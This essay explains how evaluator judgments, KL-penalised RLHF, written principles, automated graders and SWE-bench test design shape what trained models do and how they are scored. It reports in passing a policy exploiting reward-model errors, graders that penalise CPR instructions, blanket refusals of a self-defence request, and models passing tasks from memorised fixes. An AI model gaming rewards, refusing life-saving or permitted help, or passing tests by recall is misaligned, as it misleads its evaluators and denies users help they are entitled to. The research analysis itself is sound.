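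New kinds of output are a harder test for a reward model than new evaluators. Bai and colleagues gave their reward model two human-written answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. In one, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was fluent but claimed that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 votes, when there are 538 electors and a majority is 270. The reward model scored the second answer much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that this happened because it had trained only on model-written outputs and had seen nothing like this answer.

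They also tested when a policy starts to benefit from a reward model's errors. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained a policy on the first model's scores, and checked the policy's outputs with the second model. The two models' scores stayed close for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policy's outputs higher than the second did. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so some of the first model's extra reward probably reflected chance features of its half, which no evaluator had meant to reward.

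### Optimising the policy

In the last step, engineers adjust the policy to raise its average score. If they did nothing else, the optimal policy would always give the top-scoring output. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of 51% of evaluators preferring one answer and 49% the other, where the policy would give the majority's answer every time.

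Engineers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π_ref, and look for the policy π that maximises

E[r] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref)

E[r] is the average score of outputs drawn from π. KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same outputs. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π favours outputs that were rare at the start. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution:

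π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side needs rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. When only A and B are possible, the rescaling factor cancels out of the odds of B against A. Those odds are the starting odds multiplied by exp(1.39/λ), which equals 4 to the power 1/λ.

| λ | Factor multiplying the odds of B | B's share if the starting policy gives it 50% of the time | B's share if the starting policy gives it 10% of the time |
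|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 94% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 | 99.9999% | 99.999% |

If the policy starts out equally likely to give either summary and λ = 1, it ends up giving B exactly as often as evaluators chose it. With λ = 0.2, the odds in favor of B rise to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, so the policy almost never gives Summary A. Both summaries followed the instruction, and one evaluator in five preferred A. The policy nevertheless comes close to a rule that incident summaries must be long and keep the caveat, even if no evaluator believed in such a rule.

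The size of the penalty explains the difference. Moving from an even split to 80% raises the average score by 0.42 and the KL divergence by 0.19. Moving from an even split to 99.9% raises both by 0.69. When λ is 1, the move to 99.9% gains almost nothing, because the penalty cancels the increase in score. When λ is 0.2, the penalty for the same move is only 0.14, which leaves a net gain of 0.55.

The starting policy also affects the result, as the last column shows. When λ is 1, a policy that rarely wrote long summaries still usually writes short ones, even though evaluators prefer long ones. If the starting policy gives an output zero probability, the solution does too, however highly evaluators would have ranked that output. Xiao and colleagues show that the starting policy can distort the result in this way even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

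Engineers often set λ lower than most of the values in the table. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, a policy that starts evenly split between two answers would end up giving the majority's answer about 98% of the time, even if the majority is only 51%. These figures describe the best possible policy under the formula, and real training may stop well before reaching it. The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the scores, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size in a particular model. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early cannot entirely remove the bias, since training still moves the policy toward a biased target.

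Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a way of updating beliefs. The starting policy is the prior, and the reward supplies evidence. The evaluators' 80% preference is evidence of 4 to 1 in favour of B, and setting λ to 0.2 counts that evidence five times. Engineers choose λ, so they decide how strongly the majority's preference influences the policy. Evaluators do not usually address this when they compare outputs.

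Whether the amplification does harm depends on why evaluators disagreed, but the reward model gives the same 1.39 whatever the reason. If the one in five who chose A overlooked the caveat, a policy that nearly always gives B removes their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this benefit and note that researchers attribute much of the disagreement in Anthropic's data to random error. But if the evaluators who chose A had a different kind of manager in mind, the policy discards a legitimate reading of the instruction.

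Slocum and colleagues propose weakening the effect by splitting the KL penalty into two terms, one that keeps the policy close to its start and one that rewards variety, and weighting each separately. With a suitable weight on variety, the policy reproduces the evaluators' proportions, apart from the influence of the starting policy. In their experiments, however, an intermediate setting worked better than exact proportions, because quality fell as variety increased.

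Matching proportions would not necessarily help the manager either. She receives one summary, and a policy that gives her A one time in five does so at random, whether or not she has a decision to make that afternoon. If nothing is known about her needs, always giving the summary that is better on average is reasonable. It serves her poorly when the request, or a question to her, could have shown which summary she needed.

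Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) combines the two formulas so that engineers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy then implies a score for each output, equal to λ·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for the prompt. According to Slocum and colleagues, the best policy under this method amplifies majorities in the same way.

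### Tracing a behaviour back to the evaluators

After training, developers can sometimes guess which instruction produced a behaviour. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately, although the cannonball would very probably destroy the pumpkin. They suspect that this hedging came partly from their instruction to evaluators to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about uncertainty. Evaluators may have favoured outputs that hedged, and the reward model may then have learned to score such outputs higher. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training another model without the instruction.

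A policy can also fail to learn part of its evaluators' judgment. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on human comparisons could closely reproduce how people weighed competing principles, but that RLHF may not be enough to make a policy weigh them the same way. The policy's behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to what its evaluators chose.

Outsiders know even less about current models. Lambert's September 2026 edition describes how a developer and a data company agree on long instructions with corner cases and priorities, then exchange data in weekly batches. The developer may reject much of the early data for poor quality, which also affects the target. Lambert cites the 2022 InstructGPT document as a published example of such instructions. OpenAI now publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave, but Lambert says outsiders don't know exactly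 how it translates into data collection. If a model departs from the Model Spec, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators' instructions differed from it, the evaluators read the instructions in an unexpected way, or training produced behavior that differed from what the evaluators chose.

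## How much written principles leave to the evaluator

Buyl and colleagues propose a method for measuring how often a developer's published principles settle which of two outputs is better. Anyone with the principles can use it without access to the developer's training data. The method also describes how evaluators choose when the principles don't settle the question, and how often they go against the principles in cases that are settled.

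### Judging one principle at a time

For each principle on a list, the question is which of two outputs follows it more closely, rather than which output is better. The answer can be the first output, the second or neither. These narrower questions should need less judgment. For example, anyone could apply the principle "maximise length" by counting characters. Buyl and colleagues use the term "oracle" for whatever answers the questions, and their definitions assume that the oracle is always right.

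Every pair of outputs then falls under exactly one of three cases:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours one output, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least one principle favours each output.
- Indifference: no principle favours either output.

The written principles settle the consensus pairs and leave the others to the evaluator. In a conflict, the evaluator decides which principle prevails, so the verdict gives some evidence of how they prioritize the principles. In a case of indifference, no principle on the list can explain the verdict, which may be idiosyncratic or even meaningless.

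Suppose a company has three principles for incident summaries: be brief, mention open risks, and use plain language. An evaluator compares eight pairs of summaries. The results below are invented. Pair 5 is the earlier choice between Summary A, which is short, and Summary B, which keeps the caveat.

| Pair | Be brief | Mention open risks | Use plain language | Case | Evaluator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
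| 1 | First | Neither | First | Consensus | First |
| 2 | Neither | Second | Neither | Consensus | First |
| 3 | First | Neither | Neither | Consensus | First |
| 4 | Neither | Second | Second | Consensus | Second |
| 5 | First | Second | Neither | Conflict | Second |
| 6 | First | Second | First | Conflict | Second |
| 7 | Second | First | Neither | Conflict | Second |
| 8 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifference | First |

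Discretion arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which the evaluator chose against the principles' consensus. Here the evaluator did so in one of the four consensus pairs, pair 2, so the arbitrariness is 25%.

The principle supremacy of c over c′ is the share of conflicts between these two principles in which the evaluator sided with c. Brevity and open risks conflict in pairs 5, 6 and 7, and the evaluator sided with open risks in two of them. The supremacy of open risks over brevity is therefore two thirds, and that of brevity over open risks is one third. A principle is absolute if the evaluator sides with it in every conflict with every other principle.

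Buyl and colleagues rank the principles by giving each a weight w, fitted so that σ(w_c − w_c′) is as close as possible to the supremacy of c over c′. Reward models apply the same formula to outputs. A supremacy of two thirds corresponds to a difference in weight of ln 2, or about 0.69. Plain language lost its only conflict with open risks, in pair 6, so the evaluator's ranking is open risks first, brevity second and plain language last.

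Discretion discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two evaluators rank in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. If two evaluators rank brevity, open risks and plain language, and disagree on the order of one of the three pairs, the discrepancy is 33%. It is zero for identical rankings and 100% for reversed ones, and unrelated rankings would average 50%.

### Verdicts in two safety datasets

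Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two sets of human comparisons that developers use for safety training. One is the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data, with 2,354 pairs in its test portion. The other is PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, with 16,422. Neither comes with a full list of the principles behind it, so the researchers borrowed 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drafted a model's principles with input from the public. These include being as helpful as possible, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as the oracle.

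The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either reached a consensus or were all indifferent. The principles therefore leave the evaluator to decide not only the pairs in conflict but also those on which every principle is indifferent. Each principle alone was indifferent on more than half the pairs in both datasets.

Where the principles reached a consensus, human evaluators disagreed with it in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the PKU data. The PKU evaluators also answered two narrower questions about each pair. They disagreed with the consensus in 20.0% of cases on which response was more helpful, and in 14.0% on which was safer.

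"Arbitrariness" is probably too strong a word for what these figures measure. Anthropic's crowdworkers made their choices two years before the project published the list, so they were not breaking rules they had been given. A verdict against the consensus may be a slip, but may also reflect a consideration missing from the list or a mistake by the oracle.

The definition also treats a consensus of one principle the same as a consensus of twenty. Suppose an evaluator prefers a friendly reply in which the model mentions its favourite film. If the only relevant principle is that a model should not act as if it had a human identity, the verdict counts as arbitrary, although the evaluator may have thought friendliness mattered more.

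When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, no principle was favored every time, but the evaluators most often sided with those against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, as one would expect in a dataset about avoiding harm.

These rankings show which principles agree with the evaluators' verdicts, not which ones the evaluators had in mind. In one conversation, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé and get a job as a lawyer. One reply offers to help fix the résumé. The other, which the human evaluator preferred, asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. According to the oracle, helpfulness and being non-threatening favoured the offer, while avoiding professional advice and prioritising the common good favoured the question. The evaluator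 may well have objected to the lie, but no principle on the list covers users who want help deceiving someone, so the preference counts in favour of principles such as avoiding professional advice.

### What trained models inherited

Researchers can apply the same measures to a model by treating its choices between outputs as verdicts. Buyl and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and used them to train two small language models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, with RLHF. They also tested three commercial or openly released models without modifying them. The table gives the percentage of consensus cases in which each model went against the consensus, and the discrepancy between its ranking of principles and the human ranking.

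| Source of the verdicts | Against consensus, Anthropic data | Against consensus, PKU data | Discrepancy, Anthropic data | Discrepancy, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 28.9 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Reward model based on Mistral | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3, before RLHF | 66.1 | 48.2 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3, after RLHF | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
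| Mistral, before RLHF | 8.0 | 58.7 | 39.1 | 42.3 |
| Mistral, after RLHF | 9.1 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |

The reward models learned most of the evaluators' priorities. Twenty-one principles make 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 14.3% means that the model and the evaluators ordered about 30 pairs differently. The discrepancy was larger, at 32.1%, between the ranking from the PKU evaluators' answers about safety and the ranking from their own overall preferences.

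The reward models also learned much of the human tendency to go against the consensus. If those human verdicts had been random errors, a model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons should have averaged many of them out. This may have happened to some extent in Anthropic's data, where the rate fell from 28.9% to about 22%. The rest may reflect a real difference between the crowdworkers' standards and the list, or error in the reward models, which predicted only about 75% of the human choices in that dataset.

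The language models did not move towards the evaluators' priorities after RLHF. The discrepancy was slightly higher in all four comparisons, though the changes are too small to separate from chance. Buyl and colleagues therefore doubt that RLHF is enough to pass on evaluators' priorities.

Their test may exaggerate the problem, because they showed each model two responses and asked which was better. RLHF rewards a model for what it writes and does not train it to compare texts. A model's writing could therefore have moved towards the evaluators' priorities while its answers to the comparison question stayed the same. Some of the figures also seem to reflect difficulty with the question more than a set of priorities. Llama-3 went against the consensus in 66% of cases in Anthropic's data, where random choice would give 50%. Mistral did so in 8% of cases in one dataset and 59% in the other.

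### Testing the oracle

GPT-4o itself scored under 1%, but Buyl and colleagues point out that it was being compared with its own judgments, which shows how much the results depend on the oracle. They presented each pair in both orders and discarded cases where the order changed the answer, which were 0.7% of Anthropic's data and 3% of the PKU data. The remaining answers are stable in this sense but could still be wrong. They also concede that deciding whether a response satisfies even a single principle, such as rejecting cruelty, can require discretion.

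A simple calculation shows what an imperfect oracle could do to the human figures. Let h be the true rate at which evaluators go against the consensus, and let e be the rate at which the oracle picks the wrong output as the favoured one. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured rate is

h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e.

If e is 15%, a measured rate of 28.9% corresponds to a true rate of about 20%. On the PKU data, e could be at most 14.4%, and it would reach that only if the evaluators never went against the true consensus. The oracle's mistakes could therefore account for a large part of the measured arbitrariness. But if evaluators and the oracle tend to make the same mistakes, the measured rate could be too low.

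The oracle also affects how many pairs count as indifferent. Its instructions told it to choose neither response if neither "clearly" followed the principle more, so it had to decide what counted as clear. Other models might judge this very differently. In *Mind the Gap*, 24 language models compared pairs of values and could answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, they gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons, although all of them would have chosen a value if forced to.

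In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had several models judge the same pairs of responses by the same principles. When two models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured only about 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself about 80% of the time when it judged the same cases again. So part of the disagreement between models comes from each model's own inconsistency, and the rest comes from reading the principle differently. The study did not use the 21 principles that GPT-4o judged, and a consensus of several principles may be steadier than any one of them, but a different model used as the oracle would probably have sorted many pairs differently.

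### One list of principles, several ways to combine them

Even if everyone agreed on how each principle applies, someone would still have to combine those judgments into one verdict. In pair 6 of the worked example, brevity and plain language favour the first summary, while open risks favour the second. The first summary wins by majority vote, but the second wins if open risks take priority over everything else.

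Clifford and colleagues measured how much the procedure for combining principles matters. They prompted language models to propose principles that would explain the choices between model responses in three datasets. They then kept each list of principles fixed and changed only the procedure. One procedure gave the whole list to a language model and asked for a verdict. Another took a majority vote of the principles that applied. A third followed whichever applicable principle had best matched the human choices in the training data. They also tried decision trees, which reach a verdict through a series of tests on the individual votes.

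Averaged over 18 combinations of dataset and model, the language model agreed with the majority vote on 73.4% of new pairs, with the single best principle on 71.0%, and with a decision tree on 67.3%. Every procedure had to choose one of two responses, so coin tosses would have agreed on about half the pairs.

The language model also matched the human choices more often than the majority vote did (64.5% versus 60.7%). It may have weighed the principles more skilfully. Clifford and colleagues suggest that it also compensated for poor principles by deciding which ones mattered, interpreting vague wording in its own way and adding criteria that the list lacked. If so, some of its success came from its own preferences rather than from the list.

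To test this, they improved the lists by discarding principles that seldom applied or predicted badly, and by having a model rewrite borderline ones after seeing examples where those principles failed. The language model's advantage then almost disappeared (65.5% against 64.6%), which supports their explanation. Agreement between the two procedures rose to 78.4%.

The two procedures still give opposite verdicts on more than a fifth of pairs, and the human data give little reason to prefer either one. Exactly one procedure matches the human choice on each of these pairs. Because the two overall accuracies are so close, the language model is right on about 52% of these pairs and the majority vote on about 48%. Whoever picks the procedure therefore decides many verdicts, even though the list of principles stays the same.

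### Why adding principles trades indifference for conflict

The obvious remedy for a gap is to write more principles. Buyl and colleagues warn that this may reduce indifference while increasing conflict, and the definitions show why. Adding a principle to a list can have only the following effects on a pair:

- An indifferent pair stays indifferent, or becomes a consensus if the new principle favours one output.
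- A consensus pair stays a consensus, or becomes a conflict if the new principle favours the other output.
- A conflict pair stays a conflict, because the principles that already oppose each other are still on the list.

As the list grows, indifference can therefore only fall and conflict can only rise, while consensus can rise or fall. Suppose, for simplicity, that each principle independently has a 10% chance of bearing on a pair and, when it does, is equally likely to favour either output. With n principles, the probability of indifference is 0.9ⁿ. The probability that no principle favours the second output is 0.95ⁿ, which includes the case of indifference. The probability of consensus is therefore 2(0.95ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ), and conflict accounts for the rest.

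| Number of principles | Indifference | Consensus | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 10 | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| 21 | 11% | 46% | 43% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 14% | 85% |

The gap that written principles leave to the evaluator shrinks from 63% of pairs with five principles to 50% with ten, then grows again, and with fifty principles it is larger than with five. Real principles overlap, so conflict should rise more slowly than these figures suggest. A response that follows a principle against racism will usually also follow one in favour of human equality, and the 21 principles in the experiment conflicted in only 15 to 20% of pairs. But some of them are opposed by design, such as one that puts the common good above individual preferences and another that puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

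Deleting controversial principles or making them more specific reduces conflicts. A principle about medicine doses, for example, seldom conflicts with others because it seldom applies. Developers can also settle conflicts by ranking their principles, without deleting any. A strict ranking would poorly describe how the evaluators in these datasets judged, since no principle always won. If the ranking allowed exceptions, someone would have to judge when they apply.

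### Three automated graders and one published specification

Longer documents give explanations and examples as well as principles, which should leave less open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* tested the OpenAI Model Spec, which the paper describes as the only detailed document of this kind available to the public at the time. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that each force a trade-off between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving an accurate picture, and collected responses from twelve models, five of them made by OpenAI.

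Some of the requests exposed conflicts in the document. For example, it requires models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts dangerous information. A model may therefore have no fully compliant reply to a request that might come from a legitimate researcher. Other requests allowed several compliant replies, and the document gave no basis for preferring the more useful ones. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence from household items, all five OpenAI models refused. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and some offered nothing else, but all the replies passed as compliant.

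Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as automated graders. Each received the whole Model Spec, a request and a response, and judged whether the response was compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of responses and with Gemini on 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several graders after allowing for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

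In one dispute, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The response gave a detailed outline of other scientific subjects. The o3 model judged it compliant because the request was permissible and the outline contained no falsehoods. Claude judged it non-compliant because the document calls for factual accuracy and evidence-based information, and the curriculum deliberately omitted two well-established theories. They disagreed about whether an omission can make a text inaccurate, much as in the dispute about a summary that omits a caveat.

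The researchers who ran the test checked such cases and attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations, not oversights. None of the three graders was the strictest on every kind of request. The disagreement rates probably overstate how often graders would disagree about ordinary requests, because the test requests were designed to be difficult. Newer models might also agree more often.

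Disagreement among the graders has a large effect on the reported results. The researchers counted the scenarios in which all five OpenAI models failed, as a sign that the document itself might be at fault. Among the scenarios on which the models differed most, all five failed in 9.7% when a majority of graders had to fail a response, and in 49.4% when one grader's objection was enough.

Graders can also agree on a reading that the document's writers would presumably reject. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against a Model Spec statement about preventing imminent harm. The statement tells the model to try to prevent real-world harm, but also to avoid advice that could cause injury if it is wrong, and to offer a disclaimer and generic advice instead. Model graders marked several responses non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues think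 the graders followed the narrow wording and missed its purpose, since CPR would prevent the harm. Training on such verdicts would teach a model to withhold instructions that could save a life.

### Narrower and broader definitions

A specification can also leave less to the evaluator by defining its terms. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) reports a test of how far a definition controls an automated grader's verdicts. Nine language models labelled online comments from five datasets as toxic or not, using each dataset's own term for the offence. The researchers sometimes gave the models that dataset's definition and sometimes one from a different dataset.

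The definitions varied in scope. Some definitions of hate speech cover only attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion, while a definition of toxicity in online gaming covers any disruptive behaviour. An insult aimed at a clumsy teammate would count under the gaming definition but not under the narrow ones. Narrow definitions lowered the share of texts that the models labelled positive by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest ones raised it by 9 to 13. Borrowing a definition from a related project can therefore substantially change what is being measured, even if the texts, the models and the rest of the instructions stay the same.

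The models' stated confidence did not reveal the problem. It averaged between 85% and 91% for every definition and was highest for one of the narrowest. Casanova and colleagues point out that a model's confidence may reflect how well a text fits the definition it was given. It cannot show whether the developer needed that definition.

Definitions did not fully control the verdicts either. When a model had mislabelled a text without any definition, adding the correct definition, examples or both fixed the error only 34.8% of the time, and errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct. The researchers also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. After allowing for differences between datasets, models whose explanations were closer to the official definition tended to label more accurately (a correlation of 0.41). This correlation fits the idea that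 a grader reads a definition in the light of what it already takes the word to mean, though it does not prove that the models' existing concepts caused their verdicts.

Across the five datasets, the models matched the human labels 82.0% of the time when given each dataset's official definition and 82.6% of the time when given a hate speech definition written for comments on Fox News. The difference is small, but it suggests that the annotators did not always apply their definition as written.

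## How scoring choices set a test result

Code seems easier to score than summaries because a computer can run it and check what it does. SWE-bench, a test released in 2023, works this way. Its tasks come from twelve open-source Python projects, and each starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request that a developer later resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests, automated checks that the model cannot see, determine whether the patch succeeds.

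A patch has to pass all of these tests. Some fail on the old code and pass on the developer's fix. Others pass on both, and catch patches that break something else. The developer who resolved the issue wrote the new tests to check that fix, and had no reason to allow for others. The issue is the written specification, and the tests complete it with details of the developer's own solution.

### Details that the task left out

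OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove unfair tasks. In one original task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had noticed that a function ignored one of its settings. A patch passed only if it made the code warn that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and whether the tests might fail valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave a 2 or a 3, or flagged another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The reviewers had flagged 38.3% for underspecified issues and 61.1% for potentially unfair tests. From the rest, OpenAI assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

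By early 2026, progress on these 500 tasks had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one implementation. In 18.8%, they checked functions that the description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

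One of the 138 comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, and a user filed an issue complaining that the tool ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted to see something like `a : String`. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, although the name does not appear in the issue.

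Suppose a model puts the same logic into a function called `read_type_hint`, or adds it to an existing function. Python then reports an import error when it loads the test file, because it cannot find `get_annotation`, and runs none of the tests in that file. The patch fails even if the diagram looks exactly as the user wanted.

This verdict is a mistake in the sense discussed earlier, rather than one way of filling a gap. The user said what the diagram should show, and a patch that shows it does what the issue asked, whatever its author called the function. The scikit-learn issue did leave something open. A developer could have made the setting work or declared it obsolete, and the tests determined which would pass. But the tests also required specific wording for the warning, which nobody could have inferred from the issue.

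OpenAI's example of a test that checks too much comes from SymPy, an algebra library. A user reported that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic missed the solution zero. The developer's change fixed this and two other reported problems, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure covers only the audited tasks, which were the ones most likely to be flawed. It corresponds to 82 tasks, so 16.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed if the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that also runs the benchmark, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because the projects had accepted the human fix behind every task. That is good evidence that the human fixes work, but it does not show that the tests would pass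 other working fixes.

A pass can mislead as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning included the possibility that Django might have added this parameter in a later version. OpenAI found that all the leading models it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions word for word. On a task like this, a model that has memorized the project's later history can pass where an equally skilled model fails.

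Another Django task shows what happens when models do not guess a detail the tests require. A date field on a web form crashed when a user submitted an extremely large year. The developer's fix returned the text "0-0-0", and the hidden tests check for exactly that. None of the fifteen submitted patches passed. According to *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), thirteen of them instead extended the code's existing error handling to cover the new error. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that the field already returned the user's input for other invalid dates, so doing the same here is a reasonable fix.

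### Judging whether a task is flawed

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test built by the data company Scale AI. Its task descriptions include requirements and interfaces written by people, which should leave less unspecified. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

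An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents explored the project's code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This review counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

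Two careful reviews of the same 286 tasks differed by 49 tasks, and they also disagreed about what was wrong. On the tasks the agents flagged, the engineers' choice of category overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The engineers said the main problem was tests that let incomplete fixes pass in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Some of this disagreement is hard to avoid, because whether a description is too vague depends on what its reader is expected to work out. OpenAI counted a prompt as underspecified only if it left out requirements that were "not reasonably inferable", since a developer can often settle a doubtful point by reading the surrounding code. Someone has to decide how much inference is reasonable. OpenAI takes the difference to mean that the agents' review was conservative. That may be right, but neither review could be checked against an independent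 standard, and neither could catch flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

A model can pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means 587 passes. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers thought the main fault in about 69 tasks was that the tests were too easy. Even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed at least about 36 broken tasks with a different main fault. It may have guessed the missing details, followed the project's conventions or remembered the original code, and its score does not distinguish between these.

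Other groups have made similar counts:

| Test | Who judged | What they counted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI | Incorrect, ambiguous or impossible tasks | 5–10% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's engineers | Serious flaws, if the unaudited tasks are sound | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Two language models (Aggarwal and Hu) | Tests that would fail some reasonable fix | 23% |
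| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI's agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI's engineers | Broken tasks | 34.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Two language models (Aggarwal and Hu) | Tests that would fail some reasonable fix | 35% |

Aggarwal and Hu asked both models to imagine that competent developers, who had read the description but had not seen the tests or the original fix, each wrote a correct fix. The models rated on a four-point scale whether all the fixes would pass, and a task counted as flawed only if both gave it a 3 or a 4.

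To check the method, Aggarwal and Hu used tasks that human reviewers had already judged. The two models together flagged 89% of the tasks that reviewers had singled out for unfair tests, and 4% of those that reviewers had cleared and nearly every strong submission had solved. Judging alone, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 18% of the cleared tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4%, so the published share would have been higher with GPT-6.1 Sol as the only judge.

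In each of the four cleared tasks that both models flagged, the models pointed to an arbitrary choice that the tests enforce, such as the exact text of an error message. The tests are unfair by Aggarwal and Hu's definition, because a solution that made another sensible choice would fail. But they have hardly affected scores, because almost every leading submission happened to make the required choice. Whether such a task needs repair depends on whether the benchmark is meant to be fair to any possible solution or only to the solutions that current models write.

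### Changing the test or changing the description

When a test is stricter than the description, the benchmark's maintainers can loosen the test, which lets more solutions pass, or add the missing detail to the description, which keeps the stricter requirement.

Aggarwal and Hu tried the first on SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best submissions had solved on average 31% of the tasks that the models flagged, against 88% of the others. For each flagged task, Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests to drop requirements that the issue did not specify. Aggarwal and Hu kept a rewritten test only if the unfixed code still failed it, the developer's fix passed it and previously successful patches still passed. They then ran the rewritten tests on 2,186 patches that had failed the original ones, and 61% passed.

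If all those patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper limit, because a looser test lets more patches through whether or not the original was unfair. When they had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the previously failed patches passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. One rewritten pylint test would also accept a wrong file path if it contained the word "pylint". Whoever loosens a test has to decide which parts of it matter, and the loosened test can pass incorrect patches.

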